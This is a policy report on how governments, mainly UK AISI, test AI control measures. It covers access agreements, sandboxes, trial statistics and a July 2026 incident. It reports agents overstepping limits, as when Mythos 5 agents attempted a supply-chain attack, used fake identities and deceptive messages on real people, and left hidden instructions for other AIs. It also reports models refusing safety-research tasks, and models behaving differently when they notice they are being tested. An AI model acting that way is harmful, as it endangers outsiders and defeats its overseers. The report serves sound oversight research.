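# Secure environments for government testing of AI control measures

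## What a control evaluation requires of a test environment

An AI agent is a model that receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps towards the goal. The companies that develop the most capable models run agents on their own systems to write code and carry out research tasks. An agent with this access could do serious damage if it pursued its own aims, so developers use control measures, which are safeguards meant to prevent harm even if the agent is working against its operators. Common measures are monitoring, limited permissions and human review. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks anything that looks dangerous.

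According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems. In recent incidents, weaknesses in monitoring and containment let agents evade oversight and reach outside infrastructure before those systems had received meaningful independent scrutiny. If a government tests these safeguards itself, the developer's secrets could leak or the agent could escape during the test.

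Two government bodies already test advanced models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (AISI, *Our Research Agenda*). Major developers give it early access to their models under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. The Commerce Department formed CAISI out of the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 (NIST, 2025), and NIST's website now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

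### Capability, alignment and control

Most published government tests measure what a model can do. For example, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. This was a capability test, so its result does not depend on whether Kimi K3 would attack anyone unprompted.

An alignment test measures what a model tends to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, often refused to engage with safety-related tasks.

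A control evaluation treats the agent as intending harm and tests whether the control measures would catch or stop it. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* describes it as a game between two teams. A red team prepares a model to cause harm despite the controls, and a blue team runs the monitoring and other protections. If even a hostile model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer has evidence for a safety claim that does not depend on the model having good intentions. The approach assumes that a model might be scheming, meaning that it is hiding a strategy for pursuing aims its developers do not share.

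METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, makes the same distinctions under different names. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). Capability tests provide evidence about means, alignment tests about motive and control evaluations about opportunity.

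The test environment for a capability test needs only a model and a set of tasks. An alignment test also needs a situation that the model is likely to treat as real. A control evaluation needs the safeguards as well, which belong to a particular company, run on its systems and include some of its staff.

### Seven requirements

The requirements below are derived from that definition, with support from people who have run or studied outside evaluations. No official body has adopted this exact list.

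1. The testers need the model version actually in use. A control evaluation judges a pair, a model and the safeguards around it, and safeguards that hold a weaker model may fail with a stronger one. The version that matters may not be on sale: METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Nor is any pre-release version good enough. One of the models that Souly and colleagues tested was a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, in other words a checkpoint, a saved version from one point in training, and the company's agents may run on another. In UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, new tools, further training and longer context windows all appear as possible reasons to test again.

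2. The safeguards have to be the real ones, set as the company sets them. Someone has decided what a monitor reads, how suspicious an action must look before it raises an alarm, which alarms halt the agent and who reads the rest. Change those settings and the test concerns a different safeguard. Misuse classifiers are a separate matter. These filters block dangerous requests or outputs, and UK AISI, as a trusted tester, can have them switched off. In a control evaluation a classifier could block the red team's agent before the monitor had anything to judge. The environment should therefore let testers remove that filter and leave the control measures running, unless the developer counts the filter among its defences against its own agents.

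3. Realistic code, tools and permissions matter because an agent can only damage what it can reach, and because a monitor has to pick out one harmful act from a great deal of ordinary work. A toy codebase reproduces neither condition. There is also the problem of models that notice the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) identifies the assumption beneath all evaluation, that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in use, and warns that it may break down for systems capable of strategy. Some measurements exist. In Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the company, which specialises in detecting deception by AI, recounts an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the experimenters removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when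 they inserted such reasoning. This is one model, and Apollo is asking for wider access for evaluators like itself, but the effect ran in the expected direction both ways. It does less harm to a control evaluation than to an alignment test, since the red team supplies the hostile intent. It does not vanish, because a model that thinks the stakes are fake may make a half-hearted opponent.

4. Testers need freedom to produce worst-case behaviour, including with a modified model. A well-behaved model will seldom attack its own operators on request, and a safeguard that has met no serious attempt has shown very little. The red team can instruct the model to play the adversary. It can also train it further (fine-tuning) or use a version with its refusals reduced. Apollo Research counts fine-tuning and reduced-safeguard versions among the minimum an evaluator should get. How hard the red team should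 try is open to dispute. Earlier control research wanted measures that would withstand the best attacks known to humans. UK AISI argues that near-term models could not mount such attacks, so developers can save money by fitting the controls to what the model is able to do. The saving comes at a price: the control result then leans on a capability test being right, and it lapses when a more capable model arrives. AISI also concedes that existing control methods would not suffice for models whose scheming abilities vastly exceeded those of humans.

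5. There must be enough runs, and full transcripts of them. Agents do not behave identically from one run to the next, so a single success for the safeguards carries little weight. Transcripts let testers distinguish an agent that the monitor stopped from one that failed through its own clumsiness. They need the agent's raw reasoning where it exists, every action, and the monitor's verdicts alongside. METR made a similar demand for investigations of real incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*: independent researchers should be able to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts or environments and interview staff. The records also need protecting from the agent. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to treat logging and observation tools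 as security-critical.

6. The environment has to contain the agent. Testers are deliberately running a capable model with a hostile brief and some of its filters off, and a mistake in the sandbox, the closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach, puts strangers at risk. In July 2026 a cyber evaluation at AISI led agents to act against real people and organisations on the live internet, as Civil Service World reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Containment pulls against realism. The agents a company uses at work may have internet access and live credentials, and each connection that testers cut makes the setting safer and less like the original.

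7. Finally, testers need freedom to report what they found. A government that learns of a weak monitor and may tell nobody can at most ask the developer to fix it. Complete openness is no answer either, since a detailed account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help an attacker. Apollo Research proposes a middle course in which an independent party reviews the sensitive material and publishes only its conclusion. Readers must then trust the reviewer, so they need at least to know who it was, what access it had and whether the developer could veto the text. Even the first of these is sometimes missing: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors.

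### How many runs, and how long they take

A worked example gives a sense of what "enough runs" means. Suppose the red team stages a harmful act n times, each time independently and under the same conditions, and the safeguards catch every one. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of n catches in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

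p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a control measure has no misses in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 9.5%. With 300 trials the bound is about 1%, and reaching 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 trials without a miss. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers.) A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Even 1% is not obviously reassuring for agents that work around the clock, since a miss rate at that bound would let through about ten of every thousand attempts.

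If each trial takes two hours and the testers can run ten at once, 30 trials take six hours, 300 take two and a half days, and 3,000 take twenty-five days without a pause. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that the time outside evaluators get ranges from less than a week before release to more than twenty business days, and reports that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a week is enough for 300 trials if the red team arrives with its attacks ready and nothing breaks, but not for 3,000.

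Small samples can miss rare behaviour by agents. In the AISI evaluation of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World. If every run had carried the same risk, a team that stopped after ten runs would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action. But the runs involved several models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the cases, so that chance was higher for the other models.

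The bound covers only the kinds of behaviour that the red team tried. The calculation treats the trials as random draws from a population of harmful acts, and the red team defined that population when it chose what to stage. Three hundred trials split evenly among three kinds of act support a bound of about 3% for each kind separately, but no bound for a fourth kind, which the safeguards might miss every time. Running one scenario 300 times is worse, because the bound then covers only that scenario. More trials tighten the bound, but the red team has to devise new kinds of attack to broaden what it covers. A hostile agent would not pick its methods at random from the red team's list; it would have reason to prefer methods the testers had overlooked. In November 2026 UK AISI published a case study on how the choice of attack strategy in a test can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

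### What API access leaves out

API access means sending inputs to a model over a network and receiving its outputs, without seeing the model's internals or the developer's own systems. Outside evaluators often get this kind of access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* even that depends on the developer's discretion. It is well suited to capability tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that it lets testers find dangerous capabilities before release while the developer keeps strong security, and that a developer can offer versions of the model without refusals or filters over the same connection.

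A control evaluation requires the safeguards as configured and realistic code, tools and permissions, and API access alone provides neither. Both are on the developer's internal systems, which the API does not reach. Testers can build an imitation, but they have to estimate what the original looks like. *Blind deep deployment evals for control and sabotage*, a short personal piece, describes outside auditors as having to make best guesses about internal deployments or rely on proxy measures.

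API access meets the requirements for model version, worst-case testing, and runs and transcripts only as far as the developer chooses to support them. Testers have to trust the developer about which checkpoint they are testing. They can instruct the model to misbehave, but they cannot retrain it unless the developer opens a fine-tuning service. Rate limits may prevent them from doing enough runs for statistically sound results, a problem that Charnock and colleagues raise about commercially available models. The transcripts may omit the model's raw reasoning and will certainly omit the verdicts of the company's internal monitor.

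API access keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, on the developer's servers. It does not contain the agent's tools, which run on the tester's machines, or determine the right to publish, which depends on a contract.

Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) criticised API-only testing and called for white-box access, meaning access to internals such as weights and activations (the model's internal signals while running), because these help explain why a model acts as it does. Developers can go part of the way by widening the API. Charnock and colleagues, who sort access into three levels from black-box to white-box, describe interfaces that let evaluators use some white-box tools without holding the model's parameters. Such interfaces would help alignment testing a good deal but control evaluation less, because even the widest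 API only lets evaluators see more of the model, not the company's monitors, permissions or reviewers.

### Who holds the model, the tests and the logs

Testers need access to the real systems, which can be arranged in three basic ways. With on-site access, outside testers work at the developer's premises and, within agreed limits, on its systems. In a developer-hosted environment, outside testers run their tests in a closed-off area on computers the developer controls. In a government-held environment, a public body runs the computers and either accesses the model over an API or copies it onto its own machines.

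| Arrangement | Model | Tests | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site access | Developer | Testers bring or write them, then run them on the developer's systems | Developer; testers take away what the agreement allows |
| Developer-hosted environment | Developer | Testers write them; the developer may be able to see them | Developer's machines; testers receive copies by agreement |
| Government-held environment | Developer if reached over an API; public body if copied | Public body | Public body, except for records on the developer's servers |

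On-site access brings testers closest to the live safeguards and makes it easiest to question the people who respond to alarms. On one such visit in early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several novel vulnerabilities, according to METR. Developers fear that visitors will take secrets with them, possibly to a competitor they assess next. Charnock and colleagues list procedures other industries use to prevent this, such as temporary accounts, escorts, document review rooms and personnel screening. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends clean rooms, limits on time and query volume, and session monitoring for the most sensitive technical material. These measures all protect the developer, but some also limit the runs and transcripts testers can get,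 and a developer that records every session learns how the testers work.

That last point weighs more heavily in a developer-hosted environment. Such an environment suits tests on modified models because the developer can permit fine-tuning without handing over the weights. But evaluators also have material to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of held-out test sets, which lose their value if a developer can see them and train on them. A government's tests may also draw on classified knowledge. Some work aims to hide each side's material from the other. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST and the non-profit OpenMined are developing ways to evaluate a system when neither the model nor the benchmark can be shared. Some processors can also issue a remote attestation, a signed statement of which code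 is running. Testers would still need evidence that the safeguards in the closed-off environment match the ones the company uses every day.

In a government-held environment, the public body keeps its tests private and owns its records. This proved useful after the July 2026 incident. AISI could quarantine its own virtual machines and search about 40,000 stored transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, without asking any company for the logs. The public body is also solely responsible for containment, and for guarding the weights if it holds a copy of the model. However, the developer's control measures do not come with the model. Unless the company also hands over its monitors, their settings, and enough of its working environment to make the monitors meaningful, the public body can learn a great deal about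 what the agent can do but very little about whether the developer would catch it.

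## The UK AI Security Institute's access agreements and test platform

AISI runs its tests on computing infrastructure it controls and reaches developers' models over a network. No UK law obliges a company to cooperate, so AISI can test only what each developer agrees to provide. Few details of those agreements are public.

### What developers have promised

In 2023 the Prime Minister announced that leading AI companies had pledged priority access to their systems for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became AISI that November. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said only that the government would seek the same access for AISI. The government also said from the start that AISI would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions.

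In 2025, the UK government reached broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that all three include commitments to work with the institute. Such a commitment could mean a week with a finished model or a close look at the company's monitoring system, so outsiders can learn little about AISI's access from the commitment alone.

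Google DeepMind's promise is a little more specific. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), signed that December, the company promises to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models as part of joint research. It also promises to exchange technical information on capabilities, signs of accelerating progress and emerging security risks. The access promise takes up half a sentence in an agreement that also covers automated laboratories and a version of Gemini for the English school curriculum. The memorandum does not define "priority" and has no clause on model weights, internal safeguards or visits to the company's premises. It is voluntary and lasts 36 months. Both sides can still make binding agreements alongside it, so a separate contract could contain the missing terms.

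On the same day, the two organisations announced a research agreement. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the agreement gives each side access to the other's data and ideas. Google DeepMind's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), says the company will also share proprietary models. One of the joint projects concerns ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is relevant to control because many monitors work by reading that reasoning. Isaac and Larter do not specify whether AISI will see the raw reasoning of unreleased models, or whether the research will extend to the monitors that Google DeepMind runs on its own agents.

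Microsoft's agreement dates from May 2026, and the two parties describe it differently. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes research into methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and into how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also covers a parallel agreement with CAISI, adds that the work will include testing Microsoft's frontier models. Neither party mentions access before release. The safeguards protect against misuse of high-risk capabilities, and a company could study them thoroughly with AISI without showing AISI how it supervises its own agents.

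### What AISI has received

AISI has run more tests than its agreements would suggest. Beaumont reports that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Several were unreleased at the time. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The clearest case of a developer providing a checkpoint came a year later, when Anthropic gave AISI a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for its alignment tests. Isaac and Larter write that AISI has helped test Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, but this is harder to check because AISI has not devoted a blog post to any Gemini model.

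AISI has been open about what it wants from developers. In October 2024 UK AISI listed the access that an outside tester needs:

- the version of the model that the company will release, and a "helpful only" version that has not learned to refuse requests;
- the ability to turn safeguards on and off;
- a service for fine-tuning the model over the network;
- regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, covering the planned safeguards and the results of internal tests.

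AISI offered the list as a lesson from experience, so some companies had presumably provided some of these things, but it did not disclose which. The Next Web later reported, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), that AISI had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber misuse classifiers switched off. The test was entirely simulated and did not involve OpenAI's internal monitoring.

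Companies have also let AISI attack their safeguards. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on a full test of their protections against biological misuse. Beaumont reports that the test exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. This is the best evidence that voluntary access can extend to tests with embarrassing results. But the assumed adversary was a person trying to get dangerous help from a model, not one of the company's own AI agents.

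In July 2026 AISI announced that its Control Red Team had tested the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. Neither the Google DeepMind memorandum nor the Microsoft announcements promise such access, which suggests that companies grant it case by case. The terms of access affect what the tests can measure. A team that submits transcripts to a monitor and receives its verdicts can measure how often the monitor raises an alarm. The team would also need access to the company's reviewers and procedures to find out whether anyone responds.

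The official accounts of these agreements do not mention on-site work. The founding paper raised the possibility of secondments, but as a way for companies to share their expertise with AISI. In May 2024, AISI announced an office in San Francisco, which puts some of its staff close to the main American developers but does not give them a place to work inside those companies.

| Developer | Published promise | Documented access |
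|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commitment to work with AISI (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release (2024); biological misuse safeguards (2025); snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before release (2025) |
| OpenAI | Commitment to work with AISI (2025) | o1 before release (2024); biological misuse safeguards (2025); GPT-6 Astra before release, with cyber classifiers off (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Priority technical access to frontier models, and joint research (2025) | Tests of its most capable models since 2023, by the company's own account |
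| Microsoft | Research on evaluation methods and safeguards; joint testing, by the company's account (2026) | No named test |

Time also limits testing. AISI sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting the results. The middle tier adds manual work and takes another one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, which use expert red teams and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks. AISI saves time by designing its experiments and drafting its reports before a model arrives. But it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which left time for little beyond automated tests. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but it concedes that nobody knows how to define the resemblance precisely. This would be a serious gap for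 a control evaluation, which needs the model version actually in use.

### The software and the sandboxes

AISI runs its tests on Inspect, a program it wrote and released as open source in spring 2024. Inspect gives a model a series of tasks and tools, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. AISI says the companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Because several evaluators use the same tool, one team can rerun another's test without rebuilding it.

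Inspect runs code from the agent under test in a sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design that separates the model, Inspect and the sandbox. The model, which often runs on the developer's servers, sends its requests to Inspect. Inspect passes each command to the sandbox, which executes it and returns the output. The agent can therefore act only through Inspect, where AISI can record every command. This separation also lets AISI test closed models on its own platform.

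The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox:

- Docker Compose runs the agent's commands in containers, which separate programs from each other but share the host computer's operating system. It is the easiest to set up.
- Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers and suits more complex environments.
- Proxmox uses virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. AISI recommends it for high-risk evaluations because the isolation is stronger.

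Testers following AISI's protocol consider three parts of containment separately: which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is protected, and which outside systems the agent can contact. An agent in a strong virtual machine may be unable to damage the host but still able to harm other people over an open internet connection. In August 2025, AISI was mainly concerned about accidental damage to its infrastructure, and it described defences against models that might deliberately attack their sandboxes as ongoing research. In March 2026, four months before the July incident, it released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

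In October 2025, AISI also released ControlArena, a library of ready-made settings in which researchers can run control experiments. AISI has used experiments of this type to study monitors for coding agents. Researchers can learn from them which kinds of monitor tend to work, but not whether a particular company has installed one properly.

In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook that describes the rest of its platform in five layers. "Evaluate" covers Inspect and "Isolate" covers the sandboxes. "Connect" is a gateway between researchers and the companies whose models they call, and it lets AISI audit the calls and control their cost. "Run" provides each researcher with a machine, data and computing power. "Scale" uses a supercomputer to host the largest open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download.

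### Isambard-AI and the question of weights

The supercomputer is Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. It has about 5,400 Nvidia processors and cost the government £225 million, according to AI Tech Connect, a technology site. The government promised AISI priority access to it in 2023. In the draft programme for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*, AISI's engineers present a research platform that runs on Amazon's commercial cloud, AWS, and connects to Isambard. They use the supercomputer for everyday coding and for large training and fine-tuning jobs. AI Tech Connect, by contrast, calls it AISI's primary evaluation machine. "Government-held" is a loose description of the platform, because AISI controls the environment but rents the machines that a good part of it runs on.

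Official descriptions of the agreements, the playbook and the supercomputer contain no record of any company placing a closed model's weights on Isambard-AI or elsewhere on AISI's platform. When AISI writes about hosting models on a supercomputer, it specifies open-weight ones. The Isambard programme also includes an AISI talk on ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. According to its summary, the more effective methods need deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack. A transfer may still have taken place without being disclosed, since a company would have good reason to keep quiet about handing over its most valuable asset. But on the public evidence, AISI tests closed models through the developers' servers and does its white-box research on models that are open or that it has trained itself.

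Security is a more plausible obstacle than capacity, which is probably sufficient. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Each of Isambard's processors has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so eleven could hold the weights, and a few dozen would leave room to run the model. But university researchers and start-ups share the machine, and the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* says the operators were still building up their certifications for secure data. The 2026 programme includes a talk from the manufacturer, HPE, on isolating one user's network traffic from another's, which would be a basic condition for holding anything so sensitive. A company would also be taking a large risk for a test that still lacked its safeguards. Hardware enclaves, which a pilot has tried, might reduce the risk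 but would not supply the safeguards.

### The agent that identified its testers

In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment on its own platform in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* Researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was and why. They initially blocked all outside network access except the connection to the language models the agent needed to work.

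The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of the employee running the agent, recognised the cloud provider and hardware, and worked out how the platform handles requests to models. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models and used their names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of AISI's research. The team tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in a different way.

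The researchers had asked for this behaviour, so the experiment measures what an agent can discover when told to look, not how often it would look unprompted. The result still matters for realism, because OpenClaw combined what it found with what it already knew about AISI's work and concluded that it was in a test. AISI acknowledges that removing every clue might not help, because an unnaturally empty environment is itself a sign of a test. AISI would find it hard to fake the years of old code, messages and half-finished projects in a company's own systems, which is an argument for testing agents there.

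The experiment also bears on secrecy. AISI restricts sensitive information to named lists of staff and uses code names for companies and individual tests. Agents under test are not on those lists, but the one in this experiment learned things about AISI's research that an outsider could not have. Many evaluations need a connection to outside services, and an agent could include what it has learned in its requests to them. If a developer lent AISI its monitor and the monitor's settings, it would want to know that the agent under test could not find them, because the test would lose its value and the details might leak outside AISI.

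### A simulated AI company

AISI's alignment case study shows how much testing it can do without working on a developer's premises. The study used a simulated company, in which Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. AI Tech Connect reports that the study used 270 scenarios and tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. These details warrant more caution than the main finding, though AISI itself has confirmed alignment tests of the three Claude models.

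The researchers rewrote eight real research codebases to look like internal Anthropic projects. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated the computer. When the model under test issued a command, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the output that the command might have produced, and the tested model continued from there. This makes containment easy because the commands never run, so a command to delete a file has no effect. However, the setting is only as convincing as Sonnet 4.6's simulated outputs, which have to remain consistent over a long task.

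The formula for a test without failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.1% on each model's rate of sabotage if each model faced all 270 scenarios once. If the researchers divided the scenarios among the four models, the bound for each would be about 4.4%. Both figures assume that the scenarios are independent and representative of the models' real work. Two of the Claude models often refused tasks, which weakens the result further because a model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

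This is a useful study of motive, and AISI could do it with API access alone. A control evaluation would need several things that the simulation left out. The simulation had no company monitor reading the assistant's actions and no employee deciding whether to act on an alarm. The permissions were imaginary, so the study could not show whether a real assistant has access it should not have. GPT-5 was also working in a replica of a rival company, without its own developer's tools and habits. Anthropic or OpenAI could supply all of this by letting AISI run similar scenarios in a copy of its working environment with the usual safeguards switched on. AISI could then test whether anybody notices attempted sabotage, rather than whether the model attempts it.

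### Confidentiality

AISI wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, so that its test questions stay private. It also wants to share enough of its method for a company to trust the results and fix any problems found, but not all of it. In October 2024, AISI said it still had to work out the right balance with companies.

When AISI released its first technical results in May 2024, it referred to the models by colours instead of names. Anonymity spares the company embarrassment, but it also prevents readers from connecting a weakness with a product they use. By the end of that year AISI was publishing reports on named models, and its posts in 2026 identify GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in their titles. However, the title and summary of its post on companies' internal monitors do not name any company. Omitting the names is defensible for a safeguard still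 in use, but the public cannot tell which developers submitted to the test.

Developers see at least some findings before the public does. AISI aims to report its results to the company before a model's release, leaving time to fix any problems. It has also agreed to joint publications with Google DeepMind, which normally require both sets of authors to accept the text. The memorandum has no clause on whether the company may delay or alter a report that AISI writes alone. It would be reasonable for a company to have the right to remove trade secrets, but a right to remove conclusions would undermine the test. Outsiders cannot tell which of these rights, if either, a company has.

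AISI is part of a government department, so, unlike a private evaluator, it must handle requests from the public for information it holds under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Two exemptions protect companies. Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from someone else and could not release without committing a breach of confidence for which it could be sued. This exemption is absolute, so the Act's public-interest test does not apply, although a court would consider the public interest in deciding whether there had been a breach. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm a company's commercial interests. This exemption is qualified, so the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater than the public interest in releasing it. The department makes the first decision, and the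 requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal.

In a control evaluation, a description of a monitor that a company gives AISI in confidence would probably come under section 41. AISI's own findings about the monitor would not, except where they repeat what the company disclosed, because AISI produced them rather than obtaining them from someone else. To withhold those findings, a department would have to rely on section 43 or on a separate national-security exemption, both of which are subject to the public-interest test. In practice it would have strong grounds for withholding details of a live safeguard. A cautious company lawyer might still prefer AISI's staff to read the sensitive material on the company's own systems and take away only their conclusions, because the Act covers only information that a public body holds or that others hold on its behalf.

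### The case for statutory powers

Developers can currently end a test if they dislike how it is going. Supporters of statutory powers want AISI to have a legal right to test, so that access no longer depends on a company's goodwill. The argument is strongest for control measures. Companies have reason to welcome tests before release, which may catch publicly embarrassing flaws and reassure customers. Those incentives are weaker for the safeguards on internal agents, which customers never see, and testing these safeguards requires far more intrusive access.

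The memorandum under which Google DeepMind offers AISI its models also provides for the company to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with ministers. The parties state that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in public procurement, but a department that hopes for a company's investment and services may still be slow to complain about limited access. A legal duty to test would make it easier for AISI to insist on adequate access.

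The main argument against a legal right of access is that compulsion might make companies less cooperative. Frank technical conversations and early warning of new models are among the most valuable things AISI receives, and both are difficult to write into a statute. A company under a legal duty may supply only what the law lists and have its lawyers check every answer. Another objection is that the science is immature, and AISI itself considers it too immature for a test to certify that a system is safe. That is a good reason not to make release depend on passing an AISI test, but it does not count against a right of access, which would help the science mature.

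Jurisdiction is the harder problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not cover an agent used only inside a company's offices in California. British law could reach more of Google DeepMind's work because its headquarters are in London, although the company that signed the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View. Elsewhere, a British right to inspect internal safeguards would depend on companies deciding that access to the British market was worth the intrusion, or on an arrangement with the American government.

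The Conservative ministers who founded AISI wanted it to inform regulation but not to act as a regulator. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding. No such law has followed, and the government has continued to sign voluntary agreements. Its agreement with Google DeepMind runs until December 2028, but either side can withdraw before then without breaking the law.

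## The July 2026 incident on the UK platform and the changes that followed

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had set them a hacking exercise on a simulated network and given them an internet connection, and some agents looked for a solution outside the exercise. AISI has found no harm from these actions. Its own account, published in August, remains the main source on the incident.

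### What the agents did

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that serve as targets in hacking tests. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent received a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and worked on it over many steps without human help.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. An agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people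 and left hidden instructions for other AI tools to find.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Since GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run, Mythos 5 must have done so in nine, which gives rates of 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21% for Mythos 5. The other five models took no unsanctioned action in the remaining 44 runs, but these are too few runs to judge any one of them. If each had about nine runs, a model that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have had a one in thirteen chance of a clean record.

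The rates are also less reliable than they appear because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Because agents could pass information between runs over the internet, some of the agents in the nine misbehaving runs may have got the idea from an earlier run.

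### How AISI had set up the test

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems. It gave them open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI says both choices had been common practice among evaluators.

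In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep limits, but the error does not fully explain the incident, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). It said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

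AISI also had no monitor that read the agents' actions as they worked. Its security team's general monitoring of network traffic could reveal unusual data transfers but could not block an out-of-scope action as it happened.

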